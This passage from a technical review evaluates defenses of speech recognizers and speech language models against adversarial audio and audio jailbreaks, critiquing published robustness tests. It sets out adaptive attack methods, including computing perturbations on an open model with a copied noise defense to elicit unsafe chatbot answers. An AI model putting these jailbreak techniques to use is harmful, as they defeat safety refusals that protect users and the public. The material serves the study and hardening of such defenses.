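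It worked much better. The identity-based attack had barely improved its own objective even with larger budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD made substantial progress on both recognizers. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, it generally produced the highest WER of the three attacks, and the increase was largest with few or moderately many codebooks. (The paper shows these results as graphs, without exact figures.)

The WER minimum at four to eight codebooks, seen under PGD, also mostly disappeared under SoftVQ-PGD. WER now usually fell or leveled off as codebooks were added, with exceptions such as DAC with Whisper. A developer who chose six codebooks from the PGD results would have tuned the defense to an attacker who ignores the codec. The new pattern may arise because each changed token alters the sound more when there are few codebooks, so an attacker who can control the tokens gains more from each change.

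SoftVQ-PGD is not the strongest possible attack either. Prescott and colleagues ran it from one starting point per recording, with one temperature schedule and only an untargeted goal. The schedule could matter a great deal. With the formula above, two codewords that are 0.1 apart get weights of 0.525 and 0.475 at a temperature of 0.1, even when the value equals one of them. Later codebooks match smaller remainders, so their codewords may lie close together, and a temperature that approximates the first codebook well could give nearly equal weights to many codewords in the eighth. Testers could scale the temperature to the distances between codewords in each codebook.

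The comparison also omits a simpler attack, which would use the true gradients of the encoder and decoder and treat only the quantizer as the identity, a method known as a straight-through estimator. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacked image models this way. Its strongest attacks nearly always measured success by how far the features moved before quantization, because that value changes even when no token does. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) also attacks the continuous features before the quantizer. Running the straight-through attack on the same codecs would show how much of SoftVQ-PGD's gain came from the soft choice and how much from no longer treating the whole codec as the identity.

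### EnCodec in front of an audio language model

A year earlier, EnCodec had looked almost perfect in a test on Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed a noise clip that made the model output its wake phrase, "Hey Qwen". The clip worked in all ten sampled responses, even after a laptop played it aloud and a phone recorded it.

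After the audio passed through EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kbps, the attack never succeeded. At 24 kbps, it succeeded half the time with the original clip and never with the phone recording. Some success at the highest bitrate is expected, because EnCodec uses more codebooks there and they preserve more of the perturbation.

This was effectively a transfer test, because the attack was not optimized through EnCodec. It also used a single target phrase, and the percentages describe repeated responses to the same noise, not success across different perturbations. Much simpler processing also stopped the phone recording. Changing the sample rate by 20% in either direction or applying standard noise reduction at full strength reduced its success from 100% to 0%. The perturbation was evidently fragile, so EnCodec's success is weak evidence of any protection specific to EnCodec.

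Sadasivan and colleagues warned that attackers could probably adapt, and their experiments supported this. Clips failed when shifted in time unless they had been optimized with random time shifts. The attack worked over the air only once the optimization included random removal of frequency bands.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) later confirmed the warning for ordinary compression. Its attack searched for perturbations in a neural codec's internal representation instead of the waveform. Across three audio language models, it reached its target 85.5% of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. A waveform attack that averaged over the same compression settings never exceeded 26%. A defender who tested only the waveform attack would have overestimated the protection Opus provides, even though that test was properly adaptive. These figures are for Opus, so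 they do not give a success rate for EnCodec on Qwen2-Audio.

### AudioPure and its adaptive test

A diffusion model can also rebuild the recording before the recognizer hears it. Developers train such a model to remove random noise in small steps, so that it can start from pure noise and generate speech. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used only the last few steps. Their defense, AudioPure, adds a little noise to drown out the perturbation,

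$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, z$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls as the number of steps $t$ grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise in the same number of steps. The default is three steps out of 200. With the usual schedule for this model, that adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024, or twelve times the attacker's $\epsilon$ of 0.002.

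The test used one-second recordings of the ten spoken digits. The attacker knew the whole system and used the adjoint method to compute gradients through the denoising. This method saves memory by solving a second equation instead of storing every intermediate result. The table gives accuracy.

| Attack | No defense | Adversarial training | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
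| PGD, 10 steps | 3% | 86% | 89% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1% | 71% | 84% |
| PGD with a limit on total energy, 100 steps | 0% | 65% | 84% |
| FAKEBOB, without gradients | 21% | 92% | 86% |

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy stopped falling after about 70 steps and that averaging over more random draws made little difference. Those were the right checks, but Prescott and colleagues' attack passed similar ones and was still weak.

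Two patterns suggest that the gradients were not very useful to the attack. PGD lowered accuracy by 21 points more than FAKEBOB did against adversarial training, but by only 2 points more against AudioPure. Increasing the perturbation budget also had little effect. Under ten-step PGD, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.002 to 0.008 lowered AudioPure's accuracy only from 89% to 85%. With ten diffusion steps instead of three, raising $\epsilon$ eightfold lowered it from 67% to 63%, so nearly all the errors probably came from the purifier's own damage to the speech. Some of this may be real robustness, because loud random noise can make a system less sensitive to small perturbations. But the flat response to a larger budget is also a symptom of gradient masking, and ten PGD steps are too few to rule that out.

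The adjoint method is a likely weak point. *De-AntiFake* (2025) uses a diffusion purifier to remove perturbations that people add to their recordings to prevent voice cloning. Neither BPDA nor the adjoint method produced perturbations that reliably survived it, but the paper notes that attacks on similar image purifiers have succeeded and might carry over to speech. AudioPure needs only three denoising steps, so a tester could store all intermediate results and compute the gradient directly, averaging over fresh noise at each PGD step.

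There is also a guarantee, though for a different configuration. With much louder noise and 100,000 noisy copies per recording, Wu and colleagues certified 40% of recordings at a radius of 0.25. A perturbation that moves all 16,000 samples by 0.002 has a size of

$$0.002 \times \sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 0.253$$

so the certificate covers nearly the whole budget used in the attacks, far more than the equivalent radius for Olivier and Raj's voting recognizer. The price is that this version gets only 45% of clean recordings right, on a task with ten possible answers.

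### A later test on speaker verification

The original test covered single spoken words. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) extended diffusion purification to whole sentences, and Liao and colleagues later tested AudioPure on Mandarin speech using transferred attacks. The most informative later test is in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* by Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026). They placed AudioPure, with one diffusion step, in front of ECAPA-TDNN, a common speaker encoder, and compared it with random noise and with their own defense, PnP, which learns what noise to add.

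The attack used 50 steps of PGD with momentum and limited the perturbation to 30 in 16-bit units, or about 0.0009 of full scale. The table gives the equal error rate, so a higher number means a more successful attack.

| Defense | Attack that ignores the defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35% | n/a |
| Random noise, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% |
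| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Against attacks that did not account for the defense, AudioPure did no better than random noise. Skipping its denoising step raised the error rate only from 3.85% to 4.05%. Bai and colleagues concluded that the added noise provides most of the robustness. Their results under adaptive attack are evidence against this, because random noise failed badly while AudioPure, which adds a similar amount of noise and then removes it, did not.

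The denoising step may improve robustness, or it may just make the gradient harder to follow. A simple test would be to run the perturbations that defeated the random-noise defense through AudioPure. If they raised its error rate above 10.40%, the adaptive attack on AudioPure was too weak.

There is reason to think the 50-step attack was too weak. Without a defense, going from 50 to 200 steps raised the error rate from 69.35% to 81.20%, so 50 steps were too few even against an unprotected system. Each step moved a sample by one unit, so a sample could reach the limit of 30 in 50 steps only by moving in the right direction 80% of the time. Random noise in the defense makes that harder. Momentum would smooth out some of it, but the paper doesn't mention averaging over random draws. The 10.40% figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

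The study also tested three neural codecs, including DAC, but only against attacks designed without accounting for them. Under the 50-step attack, DAC had an error rate of 18.85%, and the other two had 8.65% and 9.85%. The adaptive comparison included none of the three, so testing SoftVQ-PGD or a straight-through attack on a codec in front of a speaker encoder would be a new experiment.

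## Added noise and activation changes in speech language models

In Bai and colleagues' tests, random noise was as effective as AudioPure at protecting a speaker encoder until the attack took the noise into account. Peri and colleagues had tried the same defense on speech language models in 2024, to stop perturbed questions from eliciting unsafe answers. They thought adversarial training would take too much computation for models of this size, although members of the group later tried it. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) instead proposed changing some of the model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a recording. Developers can add either defense without retraining the model.

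### SpeechGuard's noise at four levels

Peri and colleagues built four models with the same 300-million-parameter speech encoder, two using the language model Flan-T5-XL and two using Mistral-7B. For the test, they started with 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. Fifteen people read these aloud, and the researchers used two sampling rates, which gave 360 recordings.

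The defense adds white Gaussian noise to the waveform and runs the model once, without the vote over noisy copies that Olivier and Raj used for speech recognition. The table gives the attack success rate at each SNR of the added noise.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5, first trained on speech recognition | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
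| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral, with extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB, the noise has a millionth of the speech's power and would be inaudible. It still stopped more than nine in ten of the successful attacks, which suggests that the perturbations were very fragile. The attack did not account for the noise and stopped at the first unsafe answer, so its perturbations were barely strong enough to work. They were also tiny. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, a perturbation 68 dB below the speech has a level of about 0.00002. This is less than one unit of 16-bit audio, so saving the recording as an ordinary 16-bit sound file might have broken many of these attacks.

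The noise also made the models less helpful. On 100 harmless questions, noise at 30 dB lowered the share of helpful answers from 79% to 71% for one Mistral model and from 81% to 69% for the other. For the second Flan-T5 model, the share fell from 42% to 30%. Peri and colleagues did not report helpfulness at 24 dB, the level they used in their adaptive test.

### An attacker who expects the noise

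The adaptive test is in an appendix and covers one model, the Flan-T5 version first trained on speech recognition. The attacker knew about the noise and used a step size of 0.0001, ten times larger than before, because the attack needed bigger steps to succeed.

| Attack on the same model | Noise defense | Success rate | Perturbation below speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the noise | None | 90.9% | 60 dB |
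| Ignores the noise | 24 dB | 2.5% | 60 dB |
| Adaptive | 24 dB | 68.2% | 10 dB |

The attack's success rate was still rising when it reached its limit of 100 steps. About 60% of the attempts had succeeded after 50 steps. Peri and colleagues say that an attacker with a larger budget could reach a higher rate. One hundred gradient computations is a small budget for attacking a randomized defense, compared with the 27,500 in the tuned attack on FeCo. The Mistral models may also be easier targets than the Flan-T5 models, because attacks on them succeeded in fewer steps when neither had a defense.

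Peri and colleagues emphasize that the adaptive attacker needs a much more perceptible perturbation. The reported SNR of 10 dB is only an upper limit on how loud the perturbation must be, because the attack had no perturbation budget and did not try to make its perturbations quieter. The 50 dB increase in loudness is also hard to explain. Steps ten times as large account for 20 dB. For the other 30 dB, samples would have to end up about 32 times as many steps from where they started, which is difficult within 100 steps when noisy gradients keep pushing them back and forth. The reported loudness may include some of the defense's own noise. For example, if the code left every noise draw in the recording, 25 draws at 24 dB each would add up to an SNR of 10 dB.

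How loud the perturbation is may not matter much here. Someone who hides a command in a radio broadcast has to worry that listeners will notice it, but a user who wants an unsafe answer from a chatbot can upload a recording that hisses. The user could download an open model, add a copy of the chatbot's noise defense, compute the perturbation on that model and send the resulting audio to the chatbot.

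### One draw of noise per step

Peri and colleagues describe no averaging over noise draws, and leaving it out could bias the 68.2% in either direction.

The attack's measured success rate could be too low because each step follows the noisy gradient from a single random draw of the noise. An attack using expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws, would waste fewer steps and probably succeed more often.

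It could also be too high, because the attack stops at the first unsafe answer and every step brings new noise. Suppose a perturbation works on 10% of draws. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

so the tester would very likely record a success, although the saved recording would fail nine times out of ten. As with FeCo, an attacker who can resubmit the same recording needs only one lucky draw, but the success rate for a single upload would be much lower.

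Testers could average each attack step over 50 or more draws of the noise, continue until the perturbation works on most of 20 draws, and then score it on new draws. As a control, they should also run 100 draws of noise with no perturbation. Random noise at 30 dB made this model answer 1.7% of the questions unsafely within three tries, so some of the adaptive successes may be due to luck.

### How SPIRIT selects and changes activations

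Djanibekov and colleagues attacked two public models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, which both use Whisper's encoder. They had three synthetic voices read each of 246 harmful questions and ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with an L-infinity bound of 0.05. The attack succeeded 79.47% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% on LLaMA-Omni. The 100% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from individual question categories in a single voice, with about 30 questions each. Neither model gave an unsafe answer to the clean recordings or to recordings with random noise.

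The defense assumes that the attack works through a minority of neurons that are especially sensitive to the perturbation. To find them, it compares each neuron's activations for the clean and the attacked recording:

$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i(x+\delta)_n - A_i(x)_n\right|$$

Here $A_i(x)_n$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $n$ of a sequence of length $L$. The defense ranks neurons by this difference and selects the top 0.1% to 20% in either the speech encoder or the language model. Selecting the most sensitive neurons worked with fewer changes than selecting neurons at random.

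Djanibekov and colleagues tried three ways of changing the selected neurons. Patching replaces their activations with those from the clean recording, pruning sets them to zero, and bias addition adds 1 to them. Patching gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio, including those of two simpler defenses. The chat score, from 1 to 10, is another language model's rating of answers about harmless audio.

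| Defense | Attack success rate | Chat score | WER on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.48% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| White noise, lowest level | 2.37% | 5.96 | 7.25% |
| Denoiser | 0.79% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Patching 20% of encoder neurons | 0.14% | 6.33 | 2.86% |
| Patching 5% of language model neurons | 3.66% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| Patching 20% of language model neurons | 0.95% | 6.83 | 3.66% |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 0.27% | 5.97 | 85.93% |

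The claimed robustness of up to 99% is the share of attacked recordings that no longer produced an unsafe answer. For LLaMA-Omni, the paper gives a few examples of defended answers but no success rate.

Adding 1 to a few encoder neurons (last row) looks almost perfect because the scoring program counted meaningless output as safe. The program looked for phrases such as "Sure" or "I cannot", and the change left the model unable to transcribe ordinary speech. Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they measured usefulness separately. They used harmless recordings, however, so those scores don't show how many attacked recordings produced a proper refusal and how many produced nonsense.

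The rise in WER from 2.64% to 7.25% with white noise probably overstates the effect of SpeechGuard's noise. The lowest white-noise level allows changes of 5/255, or about 0.02, per sample. If that noise is uniform, as in the paper's test of undefended models, the SNR is about 13 dB for speech at a level of 0.05. The loudest noise in SpeechGuard was 11 dB quieter.

### Replaying an attack and optimizing one

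Djanibekov and colleagues tested SPIRIT by computing an attack's gradients through the undefended model, saving the attacked recordings and playing them to the patched model. For the defended system, this was a transferred attack. They describe no attack optimized through the patching, so their test doesn't support their conclusion that SPIRIT withstands a white-box attacker who can compute gradients through the target model. They also say this conclusion makes tests with transferred attacks unnecessary, although that is the kind of test they ran.

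Write $f$ for the original model, $f_D$ for the defended one and $y$ for the answer the attacker wants. A replay test finds

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

and then measures $L(f_D(x+\delta^*), y)$. An adaptive attack searches for

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(f_D(x+\delta), y)$$

The stored perturbation $\delta^*$ is one of the candidates in this second search, so the true minimum is at most the loss in the replay test and can be much lower.

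An invented model with two neurons shows how patching can create the difference. An attacker can change one audio sample by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the change is $\delta$, the first neuron's activation is $5\delta$ and the second's is $-2\delta$. The model adds the two, subtracts 0.1, and answers the harmful question if the result is positive. The first neuron's activation changes more, so the defense selects that neuron and restores its clean value, 0.

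| Perturbation | First neuron | Second neuron | Original model | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.1 (refuses) | −0.1 (refuses) |
| +0.1, computed on the original model | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 (answers) | −0.3 (refuses) |
| −0.1, computed through the patching | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 (refuses) | 0.1 (answers) |

Replaying the stored perturbation makes the patched model look safer than it was with no attack. An attacker who computes the gradient through the patching finds that only the second neuron still affects the outcome, reverses the perturbation and succeeds within the same budget.

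SPIRIT's own results are a good reason to distrust the replay test. On the same stored recordings, white noise cut the attack success rate to between 1.4% and 4.1%, about the same as patching. But Peri and colleagues had already shown, on a different model, that an adaptive attacker could beat noise 68.2% of the time. Patching's similar score on the replay test therefore can't establish that it is any stronger than noise.

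Replayed and re-optimized attacks can have very different success rates. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations against Qwen2-Audio that succeeded 76.7% of the time. When they removed a random block covering half of the frequency bins from stored perturbations, the average success rate was 1.5%. They also optimized new perturbations restricted to a random half of the time-frequency cells, which succeeded 86% of the time on average. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the second test had only 20 questions and removing a solid block is harsher than removing scattered cells. Still, the failure of the stored perturbations poorly predicted what an attacker could do under a similar restriction.

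### Patching with a recording that no service has

The robustness figures have a second problem. In the safety test, the patched activations came from the clean, unattacked recording, but a real service receives only the attacked version. If it had the clean recording, it could give that to the model without patching, and Qwen2-Audio refused every clean question in the test.

For real use, Djanibekov and colleagues propose estimating the clean activations by running a denoiser on the incoming audio. They measured this version's usefulness but not its safety, so the 99% safety result and the chat scores describe two different systems. The denoiser alone stopped over 99% of the stored attacks, so the practical version would probably stop most of them too.

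The practical version also gives an attacker more to work with. If $h$ is the vector of activations at the patched layers, $D$ the denoiser, and $m$ a vector with 1 for selected neurons and 0 for the rest, the defended system uses

$$h' = m \odot h(D(x+\delta)) + (1-m) \odot h(x+\delta)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In the published safety test, the first term contained $h(x)$, which the attacker could not influence. With a denoiser, the perturbation can affect both terms. If it makes the model answer harmful questions both before and after denoising, the patch may have no safe activations to copy. This resembles the adaptive attack on WaveGuard, which had to control two transcripts at once.

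A proper test would optimize the patched model's final answer through both terms, using BPDA for any part of the denoiser without a useful gradient. The choice of neurons may be another obstacle. If the system re-ranks neurons for each recording, a small change can add a neuron to the selection or remove one, just as frames switched groups in FeCo. Schwarzer and colleagues have shown that attackers can target speech denoisers, but they did not test SPIRIT's.

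### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

The attack in the appendix by Peri and colleagues appears to be the only published one optimized against SpeechGuard's noise, and nobody appears to have published one for SPIRIT. SPIRIT replayed attacks against white noise, and *AudioJailbreak* (2025) also put white noise in front of the model. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 20% for one type of attacker and above 90% for another. This is not an adaptive test, because the attack averages over simulated room echoes, not over added noise. In the main experiments its perturbations had no effective limit on loudness, which probably helped them survive. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) used SpeechGuard's noise as a baseline in a pilot test, but its attacks depend on how a speaker delivers the request, so there is no tiny perturbation for the noise to drown out. *Audio Jailbreaks in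 Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) lists SPIRIT in its references but tests other defenses. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) also cite SPIRIT in *AEGIS* but leave it out of their comparison, and they say that their evaluation does not cover adaptive attacks on the defense.

Retesting a defense on fixed audio can also make it look worse than its designers reported. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a protective perturbation to the model's input features and reports an average attack success rate of 4.6% across four models. In the *AEGIS* comparison, Qwen2-Audio gave more unsafe answers with ALMGuard than without it on all three benchmarks, for example 22.73% against 16.70%. Those benchmarks include reworded requests, other languages and conversations between several speakers, so the results mainly show that the protection did not carry over to different attacks. They don't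 measure how hard ALMGuard is to break with an attack designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of the 12 language model defenses it tested withstood strong adaptive attacks, although many had done well against fixed ones.

An adaptive attack on SPIRIT would be practical. Its code is public, and the original attack took about a day per question category for Qwen2-Audio on two graphics cards. *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model*, an article from MBZUAI, the designers' university, reports that inference takes about three times as long with the defense. As a rough estimate, an adaptive attack on one category of 30 questions would therefore take about three days.

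## A speech language model adversarially trained to refuse

In 2025, Alexos, Peri and colleagues perturbed harmful spoken questions during training and taught the model to refuse them (*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*). This changes the model's weights, which SpeechGuard's noise and SPIRIT's patching do not. In their main test, the larger of their two models gave safe answers to 71.2% of harmful questions, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety tuning.

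### Teaching refusals on perturbed speech

The speech encoder is a conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention. A few convolutional layers shorten its output, and a FLAN-T5 language model of 800 million or 3 billion parameters writes the answer. Training had three stages:

1. **Recognizing speech:** 26 passes through 960 hours of audiobooks.
2. **Answering questions:** 200 passes through 160,000 synthetic spoken questions, about 150 hours, paired with written answers. This produced the base model.
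3. **Refusing:** 100 more passes, alternating between perturbed harmful questions and ordinary harmless ones.

The harmful set had 6,600 recordings totaling 4 hours, or about two seconds each. Text-to-speech programs read each question in 2 to 26 voices. For comparison, Alexos and colleagues tuned the base model for 100 passes on the unperturbed harmful questions.

For each harmful question $x$, the attack looks for a perturbation that makes a compliant reply $y_{\text{aff}}$, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", more likely. Training then makes a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$ more likely on the same perturbed audio:

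$$\delta^* \approx \arg\min_{\delta}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y_{\text{aff}}), \qquad \min_\theta\; L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y_{\text{ref}})$$

In the objective that Mądry and colleagues used, the attack raises the same loss that training lowers. Here the two losses differ, so the attack doesn't necessarily find the perturbation that does most harm to the refusal. (The paper's formula shows only the loss for the compliant reply, but its algorithm uses both.)

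The third stage used LoRA, a method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{10}{16}\,BA$$

$B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, 1.6% as many as the matrix. Alexos and colleagues don't specify which layers received these corrections or whether they kept training the convolutional layers. In SpeechGuard, which had a similar design, Peri and colleagues froze the speech encoder and the language model's original weights. If the encoder was frozen here too, perturbations distort its output as much as before, and the language model has learned to refuse despite the distortion. That training would probably do little to protect other tasks, such as transcription.

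### Safety rates under attack

The safety rate is the share of harmful questions that did not get an unsafe answer:

$$\text{safety rate} = \frac{N - N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N}$$

$N$ includes questions that the model answered unsafely before any attack. Peri and colleagues excluded such questions from the attack success rates in SpeechGuard, so those rates are not directly comparable with 100% minus a safety rate.

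The test used 66 synthetic recordings held back from training. The attack computed new perturbations for each model from that model's own weights, in 50 steps of size 0.001.

| Model | Safe, no attack | Safe under attack | Relevant answers under attack | Average steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, base | 48.4% | 4.5% | 53% | 5 |
| Smaller, safety tuning | 85.3% | 7.6% | 69% | 13 |
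| Smaller, adversarial training | 90.7% | 33.3% | 79% | 19 |
| Larger, base | 59.1% | 12.1% | 78% | 8 |
| Larger, safety tuning | 97.0% | 48.5% | 83% | 17 |
| Larger, adversarial training | 100% | 71.2% | 86% | 19 |

Alexos and colleagues report a gain over safety tuning of 45% to 300%, depending on the model. The smaller model gained the most, going from 5 safe answers out of 66 to 22, but two-thirds of its answers were still unsafe.

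From its description, the last column appears to average only the attacks that succeeded. If so, it understates the difference between the larger models. Counting each failed attack as 50 steps gives averages of about 33 for safety tuning and 41 for adversarial training. Both are minimums, since nobody knows how many steps the failed attacks would have needed.

The base model's 59.1% safety rate without an attack is surprisingly low. In SpeechGuard, a FLAN-T5 model of the same size, trained on a similar mix of spoken questions, was safe on 97.5% of harmful questions. The two studies used different questions and judges, which may explain much of the gap.

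### The effect of the harmless questions

The amount of harmless speech in the third stage mattered as much as the perturbations. With 25,000 harmless questions, the adversarially trained larger model was safe only 18.2% of the time under attack, far worse than with ordinary safety tuning. Its safety rate rose to 60.6% with 50,000 questions and 71.2% with all 160,000. The smaller model's rates for the same three amounts were 25.8%, 33.3% and 19.7%.

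Alexos and colleagues suggest that the smaller model overfits when trained on too much harmless data. This doesn't explain why the larger model gave so many unsafe answers when trained on too little. They report one result per setting, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. Choosing the best of three mixtures on the same 66 test questions also makes the best result look slightly better than it is.

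A bigger problem with the comparison is that, according to the paper's description, safety tuning used only harmful questions, while adversarial training alternated them with harmless ones. Part of the 22.7-point gain could therefore come from the harmless questions. A fair control would use the same alternating schedule with unperturbed harmful questions. Another would add random noise as loud as the perturbations, to test whether the direction of the perturbation matters or any noisy audio would work as well.

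### Using the training attack as the test

In several ways, this was a better test than SPIRIT's. Alexos and colleagues attacked each trained model directly and varied both the number and the size of the steps. Safety fell as the attack grew stronger, as it should when gradients are usable. With a step size of 0.001, they followed the models for up to 100 steps. The adversarially trained models stayed ahead of the others of the same size, and most of the curves had leveled off by the end. (The paper shows these curves as a graph, without exact figures.)

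They concluded that the attack had converged. That conclusion holds at most for this one attack, which the larger model had already trained against. Its training used 50 steps of size 0.001 toward a compliant reply, and the main test used the same procedure and settings. The smaller model had trained against 30 steps. Prescott and colleagues point out that adversarial training typically improves robustness only within the range of perturbations used in training. A test should therefore also go outside that range.

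The attack started only from the clean audio for each recording. Restarting from several random points and keeping the worst answer would show whether it had become stuck. Another quick check for a poor search would be to replay perturbations computed on the safety-tuned model.

The attack's target is another limitation. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 5% and "First" 5%, where "First" leads straight into instructions. Two perturbations change these probabilities as follows:

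| Perturbation | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

An attack that maximizes the probability of "Sure" would select A, even though a model that always picks the most likely word would still refuse with A and would start giving instructions with B. An attack that lowers the probability of the refusal, whatever replaces it, would select B. Training against "Sure" may have taught the model to resist that opening in particular, so the tester should try both kinds of loss and several compliant openings.

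Research on text models gives a reason to examine the opening words of a model's answer. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* that fine-tuning on template refusals does not necessarily teach a model to refuse. An adversarially trained text model still complied when the attacker supplied the start of a compliant answer. Their method also trains the model on answers that have started badly, so it learns to recover. Alexos and colleagues trained on complete written refusals, which may leave the same weakness. An attacker who can only upload audio cannot write the model's first words, but could use the whole perturbation to force those few words, then let the model continue.

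A much stronger test would have required little computation compared with training. If half of the 100 passes were adversarial, training the larger model took about 16.5 million gradient computations for the perturbations alone. Attacking all 66 test recordings with 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points would take 660,000 gradient computations, or 4% as many, not counting the computation needed to generate and judge the answers.

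### No projection and no stated budget

Alexos and colleagues say they left out the projection that keeps PGD within its budget because the attack was barely perceptible without it, with an SNR above 50 dB. Without the projection, the only limit on how far a sample can move is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The table gives that limit for 50 steps, with the safety rates of the larger models.

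| Step size | Furthest a sample can move | Base | Safety tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 59.1% | 97.0% | 100% |
| 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 41.5% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 40.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 28.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.0005 | 0.025 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

(A few of these percentages, such as 81.2%, are not whole numbers out of 66, so some answers were probably missing.)

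The figure of 50 dB is hard to reconcile with the largest step size. A single step moves nearly every sample by 0.001. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the SNR is then

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.05}{0.001} \approx 34 \text{ dB}$$

and further steps usually make the perturbation louder. To stay at 50 dB after one step, the speech would need a level of about 0.32, which is extremely loud. In SpeechGuard, a step size of 0.00001 had produced perturbations about 60 dB below the speech. Steps a hundred times larger, in a similar pattern, would make them 40 dB louder, for an SNR of about 20 dB. Listeners would probably hear that. The 50 dB may describe attacks with smaller steps, or the software may have scaled the audio differently.

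Leaving out the projection gives the attacker more freedom, so it doesn't make the model look more robust than it is. But the 71.2% figure has no perturbation budget attached, so readers can't compare it with another defense at equal loudness. Larger steps also change the search and allow a louder perturbation, and readers can't separate these two effects from the table.

Safety was still falling at the largest step size Alexos and colleagues tried. The adversarially trained model's safety fell another 6 points when the step size rose from 0.0005 to 0.001. A better design would fix the budget with a projection, then vary the step size and the number of steps within it. Chen and colleagues did this for speaker recognition and found that smaller steps worked better.

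### The uncertainty from 66 questions

The headline result of 71.2% is 47 safe answers out of 66. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 47/66$, $n = 66$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 59% to 81%. For the safety-tuned model, with 32 safe answers, it runs from 37% to 60%.

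The difference between the two models is probably not due to chance. The measured gain is 22.7 points, and if the two results are treated as independent, the real gain could be anywhere from about 6 to 39 points. Both models were tested on the same questions, so comparing them question by question could narrow this range, but that would require the individual results.

These calculations assume 66 unrelated questions. Alexos and colleagues recorded each harmful question in several voices and held back 66 recordings for testing, but did not say whether they split the data by question or by recording. If they split it by recording, the model may have trained on some of the test questions in other voices, which would make the safety rates too high. Some of the 66 recordings may also contain the same question, which would make the intervals too narrow.

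The test voices were also synthetic, like those in training. Using the 180 questions that people read aloud for SpeechGuard would test the model on real speech. It would also reduce the margin of error to about 7 points for a result near 71%.

### A judge that missed a third of the unsafe answers

A language model classified the answers as safe or unsafe. To check its labels, four people labeled 100 randomly chosen answers, 25 each. The model had flagged 65% of the answers that people considered unsafe.

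If the judge missed unsafe answers at that rate in the main test, the true safety rate was lower than 71.2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction from medical screening. If $p$ is the share of answers the judge flags, $r$ the share of unsafe answers it catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers it flags by mistake, then

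$$\text{true unsafe rate} = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

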